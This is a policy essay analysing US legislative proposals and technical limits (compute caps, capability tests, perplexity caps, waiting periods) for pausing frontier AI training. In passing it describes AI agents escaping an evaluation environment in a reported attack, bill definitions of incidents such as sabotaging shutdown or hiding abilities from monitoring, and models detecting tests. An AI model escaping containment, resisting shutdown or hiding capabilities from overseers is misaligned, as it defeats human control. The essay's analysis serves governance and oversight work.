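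The scope of an order seems designed to prevent evasion. It would cover any version of the model made by altering its weights. It would also cover any later model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, so a developer could not distil a forbidden model into a new one under a different name. Anyone who knowingly helped the developer continue would be bound too, presumably including a company that rented it chips.

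The bill depends too heavily on one politician, the secretary. It creates an under secretary for AI security, whom the secretary must consult but may overrule. If the department has published testing methods, the secretary must apply them before making a final finding, but can issue a provisional order without any technical assessment. This matters because in June 2026 Commerce issued its order against Anthropic without any review by other agencies. The bill would at least require the secretary to give written reasons, send them to Congress within three days and state what the developer must do to get the order lifted.

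Supporters see the secretary's role as narrow. Policy Gradients, a publication of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that licensed private verifiers would do the regular assessment and Commerce would intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

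The bill would also remove some federal power. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under the bill's emergency section, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. That would rule out the more expansive uses of the Defense Production Act for this purpose. It might still allow another order like the one in June, because Commerce based that order partly on a different ground, the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models.

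### How close must the danger be?

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to be present, but the harm need not be about to happen. On this reading, the word "imminent" adds almost nothing, because a secretary could say that there is a foreseeable and material risk today of a disaster two years from now.

A court might well refuse to read it that way. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had spread irritant chemicals on her rival's car door and mailbox. The Supreme Court declined to apply a very broad statutory definition of "chemical weapon" literally, partly because nobody would ordinarily call what she used a chemical weapon. Judges could similarly reason that nobody would ordinarily call a distant danger imminent, particularly as the section's heading includes the words "emergency orders". A cautious secretary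 would probably reserve the power for harm that could plausibly come within weeks or months.

Developers would have to report many events that would not justify an order. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the bill, including loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights, require no harm. It concludes that the government would "still only act on large events". That is a little too strong, because an order requires only the risk of a large event. After the Hugging Face attack, a secretary could have argued that agents which had broken out once might do a billion dollars of damage next time. But a small escape without that risk would lead only to a report.

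### The AI Kill Switch Act needs an incident first

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. An incident would be covered if an AI system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its abilities or actions from monitoring, or pursued a goal that its developer and operator did not intend, even if no damage resulted. An incident would also be covered if a system's unintended behaviour killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of economic damage. These thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's 50 casualties or $1 billion.

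The secretary's response would have to be proportionate. It could range from suspending one user's account to cutting off every user or shutting the system down. Companies would have to maintain the technical means to do these things. The department would also have to consider requiring them to be able to take milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling a single ability or moving customers to an earlier version. That flexibility is useful where hospitals or power companies depend on a model.

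An order would have no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. It could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. The order would remain in force in the meantime, and the department would have to verify compliance itself, for example by inspecting the site.

These powers all concern systems in use. The bill applies to companies that offer a system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and each action it lists would stop people using the system or stop it running. The list is not exhaustive, so a secretary who read the bill broadly might order a halt to further training of the same system, but a court would probably want clearer wording before upholding that order.

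It is unclear whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face attack, even though it is the sort of event the sponsors had in mind. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack began in an evaluation, so the government would have to argue that the agents were no longer being tested once they left the locked environment. It would also face the objection that one of the models involved was unreleased, so the company had not offered it to anyone.

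### A ban that needs no finding

Of these measures, only the Sanders and Casar proposal is a moratorium in the full sense. It would apply without anyone having to show that a particular model is dangerous. Before the pause could end, a new cabinet-level agency would have to be ready to act as regulator. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence built anyway.

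A president who opposed this pause could not end it by appointing nobody to run the agency, because the agency would then write no rules and the pause would continue. This creates a strong incentive to get the agency working, but an ordinary dispute over appointments could also keep the whole industry stopped for years.

The permanent ban has a more basic problem, which is that it defines some of the systems it covers by their ability rather than their danger. It covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, but also any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models already on sale may come close to meeting the ability test. Amodei wrote in November that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond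 our control’*.

A prosecutor would therefore have to establish how broad a range is broad enough, and which humans the system should be compared with. A defendant facing up to 20 years in prison would argue that the law is unconstitutionally vague because it doesn't tell people what it forbids. The sponsors could fix this by letting the new agency define the measure in advance. Until the agency did so, a careful company would avoid building anything close to the limit, which some supporters of the ban would welcome.

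### What senators have drafted

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme that tests advanced systems for dangerous behaviour. Developers would have to take part, and according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), any that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day. A poor test result would not by itself keep a model off the market, but it would leave officials much better placed to ask Congress for further powers.

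Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (US Senate, 2026) would only delay a release. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, 21 days before putting it on the market, but the agency could not then veto the release. If the developer failed to comply, the attorney general would give it seven days to withdraw the model and provide access, then seek fines of at least $100,000 a day. The minimum fine amounts to $36.5 million a year, which a frontier developer could choose to pay instead of complying.

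The most serious attempt at a compromise came from Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat). Their draft would create a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The senators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should test the models.

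One option in the Senate talks was to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty might affect training indirectly, since a company that trains a dangerous model carelessly has arguably not taken reasonable steps. But according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), the talks had stalled by the end of September, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the election. Cruz also blocked a separate bill to create an AI safety board.

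### What Anthropic proposed in October and November

Anthropic has asked for three different stopping powers in six months. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's June proposal to let a government agency block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft.

By October, Anthropic was circulating a narrower draft bill among lawmakers. It would let the government block a model's release or use only with a judge's approval, and only if there was an imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would also override certain state AI laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories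 had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

The comparison supports him. Both use the same casualty and damage figures, but the FRONTIER Act covers development and lets the secretary act before any court is involved. After the June order, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge to decide. But having to go to court might be a smaller obstacle than having to show "imminent risk". American courts issue temporary restraining orders within days, sometimes hours, when the evidence is there, but a fast procedure doesn't help an official who has no evidence of imminent harm.

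On 30 November Amodei asked for much more. His second essay on pacing sets out five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises:

- Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model before they trained it or used it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block those it found unsafe.
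- Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers would observe a waiting period before a powerful new model could help build its successors.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before they advanced their models further.

The power to block would cover internal training and internal use as well as commercial release. According to HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the test would be "unacceptable risk", with no mention of imminence, and the government would follow a defined administrative process. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes a further power under the fifth principle, which would let the government stop training when a model's capabilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Amodei has also changed his position on the states, and now wants federal law to set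 a minimum that they may exceed. He would leave companies liable for harm even when they have followed the rules.

The election probably explains part of the change, since Anthropic was writing for a Republican Congress in October and a Democratic one by the end of November. But the November text is an outline of principles, so it could propose the power more boldly than the October draft, which had to define it in legal language. The outline does not yet define what level of risk is unacceptable or how long a stop would last.

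Neither version satisfies the people who want a ban. Casar replied that laws are better than blog posts and said, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." Other critics quoted by Common Dreams think the November plan would fail to prevent the most dangerous advances. Their objection is fair if safe superintelligence is impossible, because Amodei's plan would let developers approach superintelligence in stages. If safe superintelligence is possible, and someone is willing to use the power to stop training at each stage, that power would be very valuable.

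Conservative critics make nearly the opposite complaint. HotAir calls the whole AI safety field "a creature of Amodei and his associates" and predicts that the outside auditors would be people funded by Anthropic's founders and investors. It adds that the company had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The article is openly partisan and offers no evidence that Anthropic would control the auditors. Still, the field is small and its members do fund, employ and marry one another, so a law would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

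The complaint is stronger against the testing arrangements than against the stopping power, which the government would hold and which would apply to Anthropic. The company has also already accepted a delay, postponing the pretraining of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. A rival could answer that waiting does the least harm to a company in the lead.

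### Why a model in training rarely meets the test

Six weeks into pretraining, a government might suspect that a large run is heading towards a dangerous model. Suppose the model is only predicting text on chips inside one data centre, with no customers and no access to outside computers. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government no power to act, because there has been no incident. The Senate compromise, as reported, would let it prepare to block the model's release.

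The FRONTIER Act does cover development, but the secretary would have to say which incident the unfinished model might cause and how. Thieves might steal the weights, though a half-trained model is worth less to them than the finished one. Officials could test the copies of the model that the developer saves during the run, but early copies may not yet have the abilities that worry them. Researchers can predict fairly well how a larger run will lower a model's average error in predicting text, but they are much worse at predicting when it will become able to do something like break into a bank's computers.

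The definition also has a gap. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that a run that has used only half that amount has not produced one yet. The FRONTIER Act also applies to anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that its drafters meant to include unfinished ones, but the government should not have to argue this point during an emergency.

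The evidence improves later, during reinforcement learning, when the model acts as an agent and may get tools it can misuse. Developers also often start using a new model internally before they release it. The Hugging Face attack happened at about this stage. An emergency power over development and internal use would therefore be valuable against an actual loss of control. By then, however, the developer has usually finished pretraining, so the government can forbid the use of the weights but is too late to prevent their creation.

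An AI law would be better worded if it compared the time until harm with the time needed to prepare safeguards. The federal mine safety law does something similar by letting inspectors clear a mine when a danger could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can correct it. Under such wording, if a model would be ready in three months and adequate protection would take six, the danger would already count as imminent. The secretary would still need evidence about what the model will be able to do, but would not have to wait until a disaster was days away.

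The proposals differ more fundamentally in what happens when nobody knows whether a training run is safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to justify stopping the run, so it would continue. Under Amodei's fifth principle, a developer past a capability limit would need to have adequate safeguards in place, so the run might stop. The Sanders and Casar pause would stop the run whether or not it was safe. Amodei rejects a moratorium, but his rule would produce one if the law applied his limits to every developer and none had adequate safeguards. That moratorium would last until at least one developer had them.

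The commerce secretary could try to get the same result by sending each developer a FRONTIER order. But each order would need its own finding about a particular model and would lapse unless the secretary renewed it. A developer that had just started a run with no worrying results would have a good case against its order. If it won, it would catch up with the companies already stopped.

### Prospects in Congress

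None of these measures is close to passing. The FRONTIER Act is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Since mid-November, lawmakers have focused mostly on AI chips. The bills with the best chance of passing this year would tighten limits on chip exports to China as part of the annual defence law. They would slow Chinese developers but would not restrict American training runs.

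The next Congress will be more favourable. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Their leaders have not agreed on a bill, or even on which committee should write it. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a new select committee on AI, but Cruz, who is about to lose his chairmanship, thinks that idea "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Cruz also said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk.

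Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects Democrats to press for frontier safety legislation but warns that divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain. Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member votes, that is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. A bill creating a narrow emergency power, with Republican sponsors, might conceivably win that many votes or persuade Trump to sign. A general pause on training has no apparent prospect of winning that many votes before 2029.

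## Which training would be forbidden, and how would the limit be measured?

A moratorium needs a rule that developers can use to determine, before starting a training run, whether it is legal. In 2023 Brookings objected that nobody could say where to set the limit. People have since proposed four kinds of limit that officials could try to measure.

| Limit | What it forbids | What officials would measure | Can a developer know the answer before training? |
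|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Runs above a number of FLOP | Chips, time and how busy the chips were | Yes |
| Capability test | Further training or use of a model that reaches a set ability without adequate safeguards | Performance on tasks | No |
| Waiting period | Using a new model to help build its successors for a fixed time | Dates and records of internal use | Mostly |
| Cap relative to human ability | Models too far beyond people | A prediction score, together with other tests | Partly |

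### How big is a run of 10^26 operations?

Compute is the easiest of these to write into a law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, points out that a developer can estimate it before training and that others can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also wouldn't affect universities and small companies, because they couldn't afford to reach it.

Take the FRONTIER Act's figure of 10^26 operations, and suppose a law forbade any run above it. With the same chips as in the earlier example, each managing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (40 per cent of its top speed), the largest legal run would take

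10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

A developer with roughly 32,000 chips could do that much computation in 90 days. With 1,000 chips, it would take about eight years, and the model would be out of date before it was finished. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, so 32,000 is a realistic number.

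The result assumes 2023-era chips, constant efficiency and no breakdowns. With chips five times as fast, the developer would need only about 6,400 of them. Chips also work faster on less precise numbers, so the law should specify whether a low-precision operation counts the same as any other. It should also cover integer arithmetic, because otherwise a developer could do part of the run in integers and claim that this part used no floating-point operations.

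Most defenders of compute thresholds want to use them to select which models or developers to regulate, rather than to ban training. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) argues for using them to choose which models officials should test, and calls it "foolish" to let compute alone decide whether a developer may deploy a model. The law-journal article also treats the threshold as a filter. According to The Decoder, the rules in Anthropic's June 2026 framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

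Mistakes do much more harm in a moratorium than in a filter that selects models for testing. If the filter includes a harmless model, the developer pays for some unnecessary tests, but if a moratorium covers it, nobody gets the model. This part of the Brookings objection still holds. Officials can measure compute well enough, but they cannot determine by measurement where to set the limit.

A government could defensibly set the cap at the size of the largest training run that any developer has finished. This would freeze training at its current scale, and the government would have to show only that nobody has done a larger run, not that a larger run would be dangerous. By outside estimates, some 2025 models already used more than 10^26 operations, so a cap at that figure would push training below its current scale. To set the cap at the true maximum, the government would first have to make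 developers report the size of their runs, which they now mostly keep secret.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation by improving training methods, data and model design. A developer could therefore stay under a fixed cap and still train a more capable model every year.

If training becomes k times more efficient each year, the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln k months. That is about eight months if efficiency triples each year, and about five if it increases sixfold. The cap would have to fall at the same rate to hold constant the ability it allows.

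Estimates of k vary widely. The law-journal article cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months, or increasing it by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. This table starts from a cap of 10^26 and keeps the same assumptions about chips.

| Efficiency gain per year | Halving time | Cap after one year | Cap after two years | Chips needed to reach the two-year cap in 90 days |
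|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 9 months | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 5,100 |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 60 times | 2 months | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 9 |

If the number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a government would still be looking for clusters of thousands of chips after two years. If it fell by a factor of 60 each year, the government would be looking for clusters of nine, and a compute cap would be close to useless.

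The estimates disagree partly because the leading companies no longer publish their methods, so researchers have to infer the figures by comparing how much compute different models needed to reach the same score. It is also hard to tell whether a gain came from a better algorithm or from better training data. Past progress may also be a poor guide to the future. OpenAI's Pachocki thinks AI-driven research could bring many basic advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A moratorium would slow progress, because some methods that look good in small experiments fail at scale, and developers could no longer test new methods in their largest runs. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be.

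A yearly review, the minimum in Anthropic's framework, would be too slow for a moratorium. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, the cap would be six times too high by the first review. Congress could instead write automatic cuts into the law, such as halving the cap every six months, and let the body in charge correct the schedule as evidence came in. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that a regulator could easily make such updates. A falling cap would also draw more opposition over time, because it would at first cover only a few giant companies but eventually start-ups and university laboratories too.

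### Would research on better algorithms have to stop too?

Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some research if they wanted to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. He would restrict only research that makes AI more capable in general or makes it easier to spread training across many small sites. Officials could keep track of the relevant researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He thinks this is less absurd than it sounds because few people can advance the most capable AI, but he expects trouble if those people move abroad or AI systems take over the research.

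The case against restricting research on training methods is strong, at least in the United States. A ban on publishing methods would face the constitutional presumption against prior restraints. More efficient training also benefits almost everyone who uses AI, including safety researchers. Researchers often can't tell in advance which ideas will raise general ability. Interviewing scientists about their thoughts would also be very intrusive for a rule that began as a limit on data centres.

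Efficiency gains matter more the longer the moratorium lasts. Over six months, gains of three to six times a year would let a developer get about 1.7 to 2.4 times as much out of each operation. Congress could allow for that by dividing the initial cap by 2.4, without restricting any research. Over three years, the same rates would produce a gain of 27 to 216 times, which is too large for any sensible starting margin to cover. A long moratorium therefore needs either restrictions on research or a cap that falls until it becomes very intrusive.

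A less drastic option would be to restrict experiments but leave people free to think, write and publish. Developers test new training methods by running them, often on thousands of chips, so the law could limit how much compute a company uses for such tests in a year. The limit would not prevent discoveries that need little compute, but it would be far easier to defend in court than a rule about what scientists may tell each other.

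### What counts towards the total?

There is no standard way to measure training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run and leave out test runs and post-training. A moratorium that used this definition would have a very large loophole. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in between came from post-training and from models that reason before they answer.

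So the total should include post-training, as it does in the FRONTIER Act. The law must also say which parts of post-training to count. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and learns from some of the attempts. By the rule of thumb for pretraining, producing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about six. If the model makes ten attempts of equal length and learns from one, the attempts take 20 units of computation and the learning takes 6. A developer that classed the attempts as ordinary use of the model would leave more than three-quarters of the computation out of its total.

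The EU's AI Act comes closer to what a moratorium would need. It counts the compute used for all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model). Generating 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data with a 500-billion-parameter model takes about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the example cap.

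Even so, the compute spent on generating synthetic data can badly understate its value. A small model that learns from a large model's answers acquires abilities that took far more compute to create than the answers did. If the law added the large model's entire training total to the small one's, almost every new model would exceed the cap, because web pages now contain so much AI-written text. The FRONTIER Act's stop orders cover later models trained "in substantial part" on a forbidden model's outputs. A moratorium could borrow that wording, though developers and officials would then argue about what counts as substantial.

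Models built on earlier models cause a similar problem. Under California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, a covered model became a new covered model if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes its legal provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. These cut-offs are sensible for deciding who is responsible for a model, but under a ban a developer could stay below them by training in instalments. For example, a developer could add three rounds of 2 × 10^25 operations each to a model that has already used 9 × 10^25. Each round would be below both cut-offs, but the total would be 1.5 × 10^26.

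A moratorium should therefore count all the computation used to train a model and the models it was built from. In the example, the first extra round would break the cap. But developers could then never again train a model that was over the cap when the moratorium began, even to correct dangerous behaviour. The law would have to grant an allowance for repairs, perhaps 1 per cent of the model's existing total. The allowance has to be small because some companies would surely use it to make their models more capable.

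Developers might also split a run between several data centres or companies, using clusters that are each small enough to be legal. Barnett worries about this kind of distributed training. It is hard to detect but easy to define, since the law can count every operation that contributes to a model, wherever it takes place and whoever owns the chips. Deciding how to treat separate models that work together is much harder. A company could train one model for chemistry, another for programming and a third for planning, then write software that sends each question to the right one. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that powerful systems already combine several models with other software. Adding up the training of every model in such a system would catch many ordinary products, so a moratorium probably has to allow some combinations whose total training exceeds the limit.

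Finally, a model often performs better if it can use more compute on each answer, and a training cap doesn't limit this. Counting all use toward the cap would make no sense, because a popular model can use far more compute answering customers than its developer used to train it. Barnett offers the partial reassurance that if a dangerous level of performance requires enormous amounts of compute per task, only large data centres could provide it, and a government would be watching those anyway. But if a few dozen chips are enough, no training limit can solve the problem.

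Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude from difficulties like these that laws should cover large AI companies rather than particular models. They don't propose a moratorium, but their idea would simplify one. Each frontier developer could receive a yearly limit on all the compute it uses to develop AI, including experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Officials would no longer have to trace which earlier models contributed to a new one. They would still have to distinguish compute used for development from compute used to serve customers. A company could also use its whole limit on one very large run, so the law would need to cap the compute used for any single model as well.

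### Limits based on what a model can do

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei prefers the capability limits of his fifth principle to a cap on compute but gives no values for them. The advantage of a capability limit is that better algorithms wouldn't weaken it. A model that can break into a power grid is dangerous however little compute the developer used to train it.

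But somebody has to measure the ability, and the most capable models are the hardest to measure. The best-known general measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how it works. METR combined several sets of tasks, from programming tasks that take a few seconds to research problems that can take an expert eight hours. It rated each task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

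In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest model on its chart had already reached at least 16 hours. A law that forbade training models beyond a horizon of, say, 40 hours would be unenforceable for now, because nobody could reliably tell a 30-hour model from a 60-hour one. METR can write longer tasks, but to time them it has to find experts willing to work on a problem for weeks. As Second Thoughts points out, models have recently outgrown new tests very quickly.

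Tests for a specific danger avoid part of this problem. An evaluator can check whether a model finds and exploits weaknesses in a copy of a real company's network without relying on a general scale of ability. But such tests cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, so a low score may not show that it lacks the ability. Pachocki expects models to get better at detecting tests, according to Free Press Journal.

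A test also needs a model that already exists, so developers can't use one to find out before a run what the model will be able to do, and abilities sometimes appear without much warning. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, early versions scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think that all-or-nothing scoring creates the illusion of such jumps, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* replies that people often care about all-or-nothing results, since a self-driving car either crashes or doesn't. That seems right for a moratorium, because a model that gets 90 per cent of the way through a cyberattack has done little harm, and the version that completes it may be only slightly better.

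If the test comes at the end of the run, the dangerous weights already exist before anyone knows about the danger. Barnett thinks it could be impossible to prove to other countries that a developer has deleted every copy. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Regulators could reduce the risk by testing during the run. They could require the developer to pause each time the run's total compute doubled and hand over a saved copy of the model. Between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, that would mean three tests, at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25. The evaluators would need to give each copy some post-training first, because a pretrained model can do much less than the same model after a few weeks of reinforcement learning. Even then, the tests could underestimate the model, because the developer might find a better post-training method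 a year later. Testing during the run would still limit how much training could happen between inspections.

### A cap relative to human ability

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's proposal, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that an AI far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, this would mainly mean showing that people can still monitor what the models are doing. The essay gives no number for any threshold.

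It does suggest a measure, called perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. For a text of N tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N.

Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

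In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric average probability on the correct token rose from about 37 per cent to at least 45 per cent. Over that seemingly small change, OpenAI's models went from fluent conversation to original mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

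Perplexity has two advantages over the other measures. If a better pretraining method produces a better predictor from the same compute, the perplexity score improves too, so such methods don't weaken the cap as they would a compute threshold. A developer can also track the score throughout the run and forecast it fairly well beforehand, which it can't do with most dangerous abilities. A METR employee, speaking for himself and quoted by thezvi, wasn't sure perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it was much better than compute alone.

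A perplexity cap also has serious weaknesses, and Pachocki admits several of them. According to Mint's *Explained*, he concedes that reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity at all. A cap would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some text is unpredictable. Near that minimum, a tiny improvement could represent a large gain in intelligence, so the difference between a cap of 0.70 and one of 0.69 might matter a lot.

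Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, an objection that Microsoft's AI chief raised, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Each company tests on its own text and splits it into tokens in its own way. A public body could fix much of this by scoring every model per character on a secret collection of text. It would still have to watch for cheating, because a cap would give companies a reason to want bad scores. A developer could lower its model's score by leaving the kind of text it expected in the test out of the training data.

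Perplexity doesn't compare AI with people, so it is an odd way to cap AI relative to them. Several years ago, small language models were better than humans at guessing the next token but useless at most jobs. Somebody would have to decide which perplexity score corresponds to which human ability, using the other evaluations that OpenAI mentions, and those evaluations have all the problems of capability tests. The proposal is more useful for tracking pretraining than for defining how far AI may surpass people.

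### Making a new model wait

A waiting period would delay some uses of a new model without limiting its size or capability. Amodei's version would bar developers from using a much more capable model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period. Safety work would be exempt, Diario TI reports. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, and to give human researchers time to study each new model.

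Anthropic is trying out a much shorter wait. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that for 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. During that time it may still use the model for security and safety research if it has confirmed that internal use is safe, according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026).

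The effect of a waiting period depends on how quickly a developer produces new models. If each model takes six months, a 14-day wait adds at most 8 per cent to that time, and probably less, because staff can keep working with the previous model in the meantime. A 90-day wait adds at most half. But if AI did nearly all the work and a new generation took one week, a 90-day wait would cut the developer's output from 52 generations a year to fewer than four, and a 14-day wait would cut it to about 17. A waiting period would therefore slow today's developers far less than it would slow developers in the situation Amodei fears.

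Officials would need to define clearly when training ends and what counts as capability research. A developer could use a nearly finished copy of the model before the official end date, so the ban should cover saved copies. It should also bind rivals who buy access to a new model on the day of its release. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capability work and safety work during its 14 days. The line is blurry even for an honest company, since a tool that finds errors in training code helps with both. Embedded evaluators could read records of internal use and challenge doubtful cases. This would at least make the exemption harder to abuse.

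A waiting period can't replace a cap, and it covers only a small part of what a cap misses. During a moratorium, developers could use their best existing models to find more efficient algorithms, and every such discovery would weaken the compute threshold. The waiting period wouldn't prevent this, because those models would have finished their 90 days long before. Congress would have to forbid the use of frontier models for capability research until the moratorium ended. That would restrict research by machines but leave human scientists free to work.

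## How would the government detect a forbidden training run?

The US government could probably catch a large American company that broke a training limit, but it would first have to build a monitoring system. In 2023 Brookings thought a violation would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower. It argued that data and computing power are easy to get and have endless lawful uses, unlike the uranium and centrifuges that nuclear inspectors look for, which are hard to get and have few other uses. It expected the government to resort to asking companies and universities to certify their own compliance, and noted that officials had no easy way to list the organizations they would need to ask.

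Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each nuclear-related item under international export control has between 6 and 59. A three-month run at the example cap of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 2023-era chips, and a developer can't buy, house and power that many without leaving records.

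To detect a forbidden training run, officials have to find the AI chips and learn what they are computing. Finding 32,000 AI chips in a building doesn't prove a violation, because the chips could be used to answer customers' questions. Most of the evidence available today helps only with finding the chips.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
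| Chip registers | Who owns large numbers of chips, and where | Smuggled chips; what the chips compute | Proposed, for exported chips |
| Data-centre and cloud reports | Who uses large clusters | False reports and false identities | In force for some data centres abroad |
| Power use and satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Small sites; what the chips compute | The tools exist |
| Inspections | Whether a site matches its owner's reports | Sites nobody knows about | Proposed |
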